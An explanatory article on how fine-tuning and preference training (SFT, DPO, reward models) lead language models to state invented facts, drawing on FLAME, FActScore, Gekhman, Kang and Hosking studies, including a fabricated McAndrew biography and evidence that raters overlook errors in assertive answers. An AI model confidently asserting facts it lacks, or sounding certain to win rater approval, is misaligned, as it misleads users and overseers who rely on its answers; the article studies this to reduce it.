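# How helpfulness training rewards made-up facts, and how factuality pairs are mixed in to counter it

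## How answers are trained and how false claims are counted

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train them to answer questions, mostly using example answers and judgments about which of two answers is better. Both are meant to make the model more helpful, but both can also make it state more false facts. Some researchers have tried to correct this by adding training data that rewards accuracy.

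Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) give an example small enough to check by hand in *FLAME*, named after their training method, factuality-aware alignment. They asked several versions of one model for a biography of Marianne McAndrew, an actress with few film credits who played Irene Molloy in the 1969 film *Hello, Dolly!* The version with conventional helpfulness training wrote ten numbered points. According to these, she made her film debut in 1965, appeared in *The Thomas Crown Affair* and *The Great Gatsby*, married Richard Benjamin, divorced him a year later, married Michael Tolan, and died on 26 February 2006. In fact, *Hello, Dolly!* was her first credited film role. She married the actor Stewart Moss in 1968 and was still alive when he died in 2017.

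The version trained with FLAME wrote a single paragraph that mentions two marriages and two children but doesn't name the spouses or children. Lin and colleagues see this as the behavior they wanted, because the model gives less detail on an obscure subject and so makes fewer mistakes. But the difference is smaller than this suggests. The paragraph is about 180 words long, compared with 200 for the other version, and it dates the film to 1964, credits McAndrew with three earlier films, and repeats the false date of death.

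### Example answers, preference pairs and reward models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts together with good answers, often written by people, and train the model to reproduce them. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, so the training loss adds up how improbable the model found each token of the example answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

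Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the example answer, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. No term in the sum measures whether the answer is true. If the example answer contains a date, that date counts as the right next token, even if it is wrong or the model had no basis for producing it.

Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). So developers also collect preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to one prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected by a person or another model, with no reason recorded. Responses are ranked by general helpfulness in instruction-following pairs and by the share of their factual claims that are correct in factuality pairs.

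The older way of using such pairs is to fit a reward model, which scores a response and stands in for a human rater during training. Developers often build it from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices they commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

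$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred over another with the same score, a 73% chance if it leads by one point, and an 88% chance if it leads by two. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Even with the penalty, training depends heavily on a single score per answer, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the outcome.

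### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning of this kind involves training several models and sampling new answers all the way through, and it is often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective by training on the pairs directly. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective just described, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

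The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from that of a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

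$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best model. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss in which no separate reward model appears. It is easier to read in two steps. First, let $s(y)$ compare the trained model with the reference on a single response:

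$$s(y) = \log\Big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big)$$

This is above zero when the trained model gives the response a higher probability than the reference does, and below zero when it gives a lower one. The loss then depends on the gap between the two responses in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

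- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser).
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally the SFT model, which stays frozen.
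- $\beta$ is a positive number; the larger it is, the closer the trained model stays to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function defined above, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Each step of training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers the probability of the rejected one. The steps are larger for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty for drifting still enters through the reference model.

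At the start of training, the trained model and the reference are identical, so $s(y_w)$ and $s(y_l)$ are both zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training makes the preferred response ten times as likely as it was and the rejected one a tenth as likely, then $s(y_w)$ is 2.30 and $s(y_l)$ is −2.30. The input to the logistic function is then $0.1 \times (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46$, and the loss falls to 0.49.

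The formula does not account for why $y_w$ was preferred. Training pushes the model toward whatever traits the preferred answers tend to show more than the rejected ones, such as length or accuracy. Instruction-following pairs and factuality pairs use the same loss, so a developer can mix them in one training run.

### Where the training answers come from

A self-generated response is sampled from the model being trained, or from the pretrained model it started as, without outside documents. An off-policy response is one the trained model would not have produced itself, because a person, another model, or a model with retrieved documents wrote it. This matters for factuality because an off-policy response may contain facts the trained model does not have.

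In offline training, the developer collects the responses beforehand and does not refresh them as the model changes. The responses can still be self-generated. In the basic DPO procedure, for example, the reference model writes two answers to every prompt, people mark the better one, and training then runs on that fixed set. Developers often prefer to reuse a public set of pairs, whose answers may come from another model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference model on the preferred answers, to narrow the gap between it and the data.

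Writers on reinforcement learning sometimes also use "off-policy" for samples from an earlier version of the same model. That usage blurs the distinction that matters here, which is whether the model could have written the answer itself, since it could have written its own older samples.

### Factual precision

A long answer is seldom simply true or false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that about 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each response into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every one against a chosen source. Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims:

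$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

$A_y$ is the list of claims in response $y$, $|A_y|$ is the number of claims, $C$ is the source of knowledge, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when $C$ supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over the prompts it answers.

A biography with 10 claims, 8 of them true, has a precision of 80%. One with 25 claims, 16 of them true, has a precision of 64%. The longer biography contains twice as many true claims but scores 16 points lower because it has 9 false claims, compared with 2 in the shorter one. It is in effect the short biography plus 15 more claims, only 8 of which are true. Real answers tend to follow this pattern. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a response were markedly less accurate than early ones in every system they tested. They suspect that widely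 repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, come first and that early errors lead to later ones.

Which of the two biographies is better depends on how it will be used. A researcher who plans to verify every line might choose the one with 16 true claims. Someone who will paste the text into a program note should prefer the one in which 80% of the claims are true.

The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well, so Min and colleagues drew 183 people from Wikidata and gave each system the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. Human annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims, and others labeled each claim. InstructGPT scored 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which could search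 the web, reached only 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. A true claim can also count as unsupported if the source omits it. Annotators marked down a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities because his Wikipedia page doesn't mention it.

Human checking cost about $4 per answer, so Min and colleagues built an automated version in which a program retrieves passages and a language model judges each claim. They reported that it estimated the human score with an error rate below 2%. *OpenFActScore* (2025) calls the two stages atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation. VeriScore, a later automated measure, extracts only verifiable claims and looks for evidence in web search results. Its main score, F1@K, combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with a recall term that compares the number of supported claims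 with a chosen number K.

Precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. A biography of McAndrew that said only "She was an actress" would score 100%. Refusals also help, because refused requests aren't counted. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests, and its 58.3% precision covers only the rest. A precision figure is much easier to interpret alongside the average number of right and wrong claims per answer.

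### Win rate

The FLAME experiments measure helpfulness separately, using AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied prompts with an automated judge. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, compares two models' answers to each prompt and picks the one it prefers. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer is picked, so 50% means the two models are tied.

A win rate is only meaningful relative to a specific opponent. For example, one model in the FLAME experiments wins 72.9% of comparisons against its own SFT-only predecessor. With 805 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is more helpful.

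### The FLAME experiments

Lin and colleagues start with the pretrained version of Llama-2 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. For SFT they use 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and pair each prompt with its highest-ranked human-written answer. They add 1,630 examples of graded answers to teach the same model to judge answers.

That judge then ranks answers by helpfulness. Another Llama model writes about 20,000 new prompts, and the SFT model answers each one four times. The judge grades each answer three times on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average is the answer's score. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt become an instruction-following pair, unless they tie. This leaves 18,454 pairs for DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but the judge acts as one here because its scores determine which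 answer is preferred. Its written instructions list points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, none of which depend on the claims being correct.

These steps produce the conventional baseline model, which wrote the ten-point biography of McAndrew. FLAME changes some of the SFT answers and adds factuality pairs for fact-seeking prompts, which need factual knowledge about the world to answer. The SFT model identifies these prompts by answering yes or no to whether each one requires factual knowledge from Wikipedia. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" counts as fact-seeking, but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not.

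For helpfulness, Lin and colleagues report AlpacaEval win rates against their own SFT model or their own SFT-plus-DPO baseline, so the figures are not comparable with win rates published elsewhere. For accuracy they use three sets of prompts:

- Biography, the same 183 people that Min and colleagues used.
- Alpaca Fact, the 241 AlpacaEval prompts that the SFT model sorted as fact-seeking.
- FAVA, 141 knowledge-heavy prompts from several sources, Open Assistant among them.

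On all three sets, they report FActScore together with the average number of correct and incorrect claims. They leave out the original FActScore's penalty for answers with fewer than ten claims, reasoning that the AlpacaEval comparison already catches answers with too little detail. The omission probably changes little in practice, since their fine-tuned models average more than 35 claims per answer on every set.

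## How human-written answers teach a model to state what it does not know

People who write example answers for SFT use facts that they know or can look up, but the model may not have those facts. Suppose a writer correctly answers the question "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", but the pretrained model has no record of the place. SFT still makes "Hubbard County" a more probable reply to that question.

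Training can also make the model more likely to name a place at all, whether or not it is the right one. Suppose the model starts with a 60% chance of naming a place, spread evenly over 1,000 places, and a 40% chance of replying that it isn't sure. The right place then has a probability of 0.06%, and the loss is 7.42 if the name counts as one token. If the model instead always names one of the 1,000 places at random, the right one has a probability of 0.1%, and the loss is 6.91. So training can lower the loss by removing "I'm not sure", without the model learning anything about Benedict. Each question in the training set has its own answer, but all of them train the model to name something, and that habit can carry over to new questions.

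John Schulman of OpenAI made this argument in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. The EECS department's announcement, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described the lecture as a talk on the work behind ChatGPT. The Decoder, a news site, reported his example, a question asking for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model did not learn the answer, *Solo*, in pretraining, then an example containing that answer trains it to reply without knowing.

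Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, retold the argument in more detail, limiting it to fact-seeking prompts. If the model knows the answer, SFT links the question to that knowledge, which is what developers want. If it doesn't, the model may simply memorize the pair, which is harmless but of little use, or it may generalize from the pair and learn to make things up. Writers can't prevent this by being careful, because they don't know what the model knows.

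The same problem arises when developers train one model on another's answers. The two models have learned different facts, so the model being trained learns to assert things it doesn't know and perhaps also to decline questions it could have answered. Goldberg concluded that fact-seeking prompts require reinforcement learning, because it tends to give invented answers low scores.

A reader commenting on Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had reported fewer hallucinations after SFT than before, and wanted to see experiments. Several groups published such experiments the following year.

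### Guessing on unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a model does with questions it can't answer. They reasoned that SFT on unfamiliar examples leaves the model with little stored knowledge to draw on. It can still lower the loss by learning one blind guess that fits all of those examples as well as possible:

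$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}\big(P(y),\, s_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer to question $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The guess $P(y)$ is a distribution over answers that does not depend on the question. In SFT, it is the distribution of target answers in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would answer according to that distribution whenever a new question was also unfamiliar.

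They first tested this by training Llama-2 7B on two sets of questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In the first set, the correct answers were evenly divided among A, B, C and D. In the second, the familiar questions kept that division, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both trained models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second's moved toward 50% B and 50% C.

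Kang and colleagues then trained three models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third had the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned without regard to familiarity, and its replies did not vary with how familiar the question was.

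Reinforcement learning alone did not remove the problem. Kang and colleagues trained models with a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. With four options, a random guess earns $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ on average. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed when the reward for abstaining was also −3 and abstained when it was 0. Goldberg had partly anticipated this by suggesting a high reward for correct answers, a much lower one for abstaining and a strong penalty for errors.

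These experiments test Schulman's argument closely, because only the targets or rewards differed within each comparison. But they all use one fairly small model, which Kang and colleagues trained on a single narrow task at a time, and they do not explain what happens when the model has only partial knowledge of the answer.

### Losing facts the model already had

Another possible harm is that a model starts giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right. To measure this, researchers first have to find out what the model knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this for PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained. They asked it each question with 10 different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's answer when it always chose the most probable next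 token, plus 16 answers generated with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

| Category | How the model answered | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most-probable-token answer was right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | That answer was right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
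| Weakly known | That answer was never right, but a random sample sometimes was | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer was right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

The sorting seems to work. After fine-tuning, models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right, whichever category they had trained on.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of facts the model did not know. All the answers were correct, and the test questions covered facts that were not in training. When half of the examples were unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% if training stopped at peak accuracy on a separate development set, which came after 5 to 10 passes through the data. Test accuracy fell to 38.8% after 50 passes.

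The timing matters because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the peak it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and taking the unknown ones out of the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and taking them out helped a lot. In the extreme case, where the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% at the end of training.

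They summarized the pattern with a linear regression, which accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. When the model learns unknown facts that make up half of the set, its accuracy falls by about 4 points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on seven types of question that were absent from training. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the founders of organizations. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that weren't based on what it knew.

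Fine-tuning on facts a model has already seen can also hurt its accuracy if those facts were rare in pretraining. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, simulated pretraining with a small model so that they could be sure it had seen every fact. Fine-tuning on the most common facts gave about 10 points higher accuracy than fine-tuning on the rarest ones.

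They found a similar gap in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They chose training questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "Soccer" or "Actor", and split them into a half about well-known subjects, such as the actress Vanessa Angel, and a half about obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. The test questions all had other answers, so repeating the three from training could not help. The model trained on well-known subjects got 44.5% right, compared with 37.4% for the one trained on obscure subjects. Both did much better than the pretrained model with a plain prompt, which got 20.1%.

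Ghosal and colleagues explain the gap by a shortcut. Asked for someone's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about that person, or it can ignore the name and reply with a common occupation. In a simplified model with a single layer, they derived how one training example changes the matrix $W_{KQ}$, which controls how much attention each token gets:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{KQ}} \propto (s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}})\,\big(\phi(s)\phi(p_r)^\top - \phi(p_r)\phi(p_r)^\top\big)$$

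$\phi(s)$ and $\phi(p_r)$ are the vectors for the subject's name and for the token that marks the type of question. The numbers $s_{\text{rel}}$ and $p_{\text{rel}}$ measure how strongly each vector points to the correct answer. If the model has stored the fact well, the name points to the answer more strongly and gains attention. If not, the question type gains attention and the name loses it. All questions of that type share the same token, so the change also affects subjects the model knows well. In the real Llama model, training on obscure subjects did reduce attention to the name.

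#### Newer models and a rival explanation

Gekhman and colleagues had tested only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and with Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same pattern. Gekhman worked on both studies, so the second isn't a fully independent check. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93% within two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When it trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed near its peak.

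Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether Schulman's argument explains this loss. If training on unknown facts teaches a habit of answering without knowledge, the names of the unknown things shouldn't matter. So they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had names built from real ones, such as Bergadena (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned the facts about both kinds equally well.

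With a million invented facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak, while the identifiers lowered it by 4 points at most. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, the losses were 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 and 3.8 for two mixtures, and 2.1 for identifiers. The loss was larger when the model's internal representations of the invented places more closely resembled those of real cities before training. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones. For example, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece.

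This is good evidence against Schulman's argument as the main explanation for why models lose facts. It is much weaker evidence about why they invent them, because Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model got that question right before training. Kang and colleagues looked at questions the model could not answer in the first place, and found that its answers did follow the training examples. SFT may well cause both problems, through different mechanisms.

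### Longer answers after SFT

All of these experiments use answers of a few words. The FLAME experiments contain a comparison on whole biographies, between the pretrained Llama-2 70B and the same model after SFT on human-written answers. Lin and colleagues report these averages:

| Model | Factual precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with five example biographies in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
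| After SFT on human-written answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Difference | −8.4 points | +5.8 | +13.3 |

After SFT, the biographies contain 19.1 more claims on average, but the number of correct claims rises by only 5.8, while the number of errors doubles. About 30% of the net addition is correct, compared with a little over half of the pretrained model's claims.

Differences in prompting and answer length could also explain part of the drop, so it can't all be attributed to unknown facts in the human answers. The pretrained model's prompt included five sample biographies, which showed what to write and roughly how much, while the SFT model's prompt contained only the request. The SFT model's biographies also contained about two-thirds more claims. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography tend to be less accurate, so longer answers would lower precision even if the model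 were no more likely to guess than before.

Length could also be part of how imitating human answers leads to made-up facts, because a model that copies their length without the writers' knowledge has to fill the space with something else. But we can't tell from the two rows how much of the drop comes from length, from prompting or from a learned habit of guessing. In a fairer comparison, Lin and colleagues kept SFT but used self-generated answers throughout, and precision was 48.5%, so the human answers may account for closer to 4 points of the drop than 8.

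### Changing how long and on what the model trains

The easiest remedy is to stop training earlier. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts did almost no damage until accuracy on the development set peaked. They caution that stopping early may work less well when a training set covers many tasks, since each task may have its own best stopping point.

Kaplan and colleagues found two ways to reduce the damage without stopping training early. One is to update only the attention layers. When they did this, their smallest model learned 1% of the unknown facts and got 93.1% of the held-out known ones right. The other is self-distillation, which penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of a copy saved after one pass through the known facts. With this penalty, the loss of known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts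 as before.

They also trained on 15,000 examples of ordinary instruction data from a public set called Alpaca. Standard SFT lowered accuracy on held-out facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, a much smaller loss than in the controlled experiments, where half of the examples are unknown facts. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 85.2%, and attention-only training raised it to 86.0%. On AlpacaEval, self-distillation did slightly better than standard SFT, and attention-only training did about 3 points worse. The large losses in the controlled experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much a typical instruction set will reduce accuracy.

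Developers can also fit the training answers to what the model knows, for example by removing answers that contain facts it doesn't know. But keeping only the best-known facts can reduce accuracy. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, peak accuracy was 40.5% after training on highly known facts and 43.6% after training on "maybe known" facts, which the model recalls only some of the time. Practice on these facts apparently helps the model recall others like them.

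Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on a set in which it didn't know half the facts, keeping those questions but replacing their answers with "I don't know". At its peak, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while a model that answered every question got 43.0% right. Across all test questions, the relabeling cut wrong answers from 57% to 22%, but it also cut correct answers from 43% to 36%. With further training, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%, without the usual late decline.

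According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took up the idea for Llama 3 by keeping the instruction-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining. This shows that Meta took the problem seriously, but not how much the change improved accuracy.

Long answers are harder to match to what a model knows. Gekhman and colleagues did not test their filter on them. A blanket "I don't know" would discard the parts of a biography that the model knows. The training answer would have to leave out only the unfamiliar details, and Kang and colleagues expected such answers to be expensive to write. They instead used reinforcement learning on biographies and on plots of films and books, with a reward of 2 for each correct fact and −3 for each wrong one.

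FActScore was too slow to score every answer during training, so a reward model estimated each answer's total. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5 and another on answers from Llama-2 7B, the model they were improving. GPT-3.5's answers include true statements about subjects unfamiliar to Llama, so the first reward model learned to give high scores to claims it couldn't judge. Llama's own answers about such subjects are mostly wrong, so the second learned to score unfamiliar claims low.

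After SFT alone, 47% of the facts in the biographies and 45% of those in the plots were true. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 53% and 54% with the first reward model, and to 64% and 80% with the second. The model trained with the second reward model stated at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones. When asked about the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog that lives with a boy named Jimmy, while the model trained with the second reward model replied only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

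## How human raters judge detailed, confident and hedged answers

Unlike people who write example answers, raters who choose between two of the model's own answers can't introduce facts that the model lacks. But they often can't tell which answer is more accurate, so they have to judge by other qualities.

Human raters may prefer an answer because it is longer, more specific, or sounds more certain. These preferences are easy to confuse because long answers usually contain more detail, but each can occur without the others. For example, "She married an actor" and "She married Richard Benjamin" are both four words long, but the second is more specific. If "she" is Marianne McAndrew, the first is true and the second is false. "I think she married Richard Benjamin" makes the same false claim with a hedge. An answer that repeats itself gets longer without becoming more specific or more certain.

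People can tell at once how a claim sounds, but checking whether it is true takes work. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for errors in chatbot responses and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They paid £0.60 per pair of responses, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, the worker had to read a prompt and two responses and check both for several types of error. Agreement was 0.94 on whether a response refused the request, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, where 1 is perfect agreement.

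Some pairs included a response to a different prompt. The mismatch made the response irrelevant but didn't change whether its statements were true, and workers had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors in these responses. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form an overall impression, which then affects how they judge each type of error.

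### Length and detail

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and picked the one they preferred. To see how much length mattered, they added a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta\, d_{AB}\big)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the overall strengths of the two models, $d_{AB}$ is the normalized difference in length between their answers, and $\beta$ is the weight users give to length. Miroyan and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.334, which means that if two models are equally strong, an answer one unit longer on this scale wins about 58% of the time. For simple factual lookups, $\beta$ was 0.156, which lowers the win rate to about 54%.

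Longer answers also tend to contain more information, so these figures don't show that people like length for its own sake. *SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, and reports a smaller length coefficient of 0.141. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 comparisons from that platform, controlling for each answer's citations and the amount of content the other answer lacked. Length then had no significant effect, while one standard deviation more unique content made an answer 4.2 percentage points more likely to win.

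The researchers on the platform apparently wanted more content rather than just longer answers. But Hou and colleagues measured unique content by automatically comparing meaning, without checking whether it was true, so an invented date would count as much as a real one. Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers' ratings rose with length only until responses began to repeat themselves.

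In another test, more relevant to specific detail, Miroyan and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site, with citations turned off. Users had no clear favorite overall, but for factual lookups they preferred the version with search. The researchers attribute this to its precise figures, dates and names. Those details came from web pages, but users saw no sources, so equally precise invented details might have appealed to them too, although the test didn't examine this.

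### Errors that raters miss in confident answers

Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten types of error, while another group rated the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. The texts were summaries of news articles, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality rating.

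Six of the ten types of error affected the rating, and the other four were very rare. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, much more than factual errors or statements that misrepresented something in the request. If ratings like these determine which response is preferred, a model that lacks an answer will often score higher by making one up than by declining.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone by putting a hidden instruction before each prompt. One instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. Two more asked for simple words or for complex, technical language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 responses. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of them personally to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of responses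 that each group marked as containing a factual error:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors about half as often in assertive responses as in those written without an instruction, although the researchers found slightly more errors in the assertive ones. Crowdworkers also marked statements that misrepresented the request in fewer assertive responses than cautious ones (2.6% vs. 8.5%), whereas the researchers marked them in more (19.3% vs. 14.6%). Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked.

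The researchers' figures are rough because 300 responses spread over five styles come to about 60 per style, so 24.6% is only about 14 responses. It is therefore uncertain whether the assertive responses contained more errors, but much clearer that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in them.

The instructions changed the content of the responses as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make regular gin instead. Across all the models, this instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Some of the difference in what the crowdworkers noticed may therefore come from content rather than tone.

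Responses that sounded more assertive also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that people reward an assertive tone, or that good answers tend to sound assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. Meta had trained the Llama model by reinforcement learning on human preferences, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that such training makes wrong answers more convincing.

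### Plain, emphatic and hedged answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of an answer's wording separately from its content. They asked 25 people to imagine a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. Each person saw 106 questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each with only the opening words of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

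Zhou and colleagues also gave questions and openings of this kind to a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The two sets of results can be compared directly:

| Wording | Example opening | Players who relied on it | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The answer is | 86.3% | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | I'm sure it's | 89.4% | 0.82 |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, maybe it's | 9.5% | −1.86 |

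Players relied on plain and emphatic answers about 90% of the time, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when Marvin hedged. They therefore treated plain statements as confident, and adding "I'm sure" made little difference. Some phrases fell in between, such as "I believe it's" and "I'm fairly certain it's", which players relied on 64% of the time.

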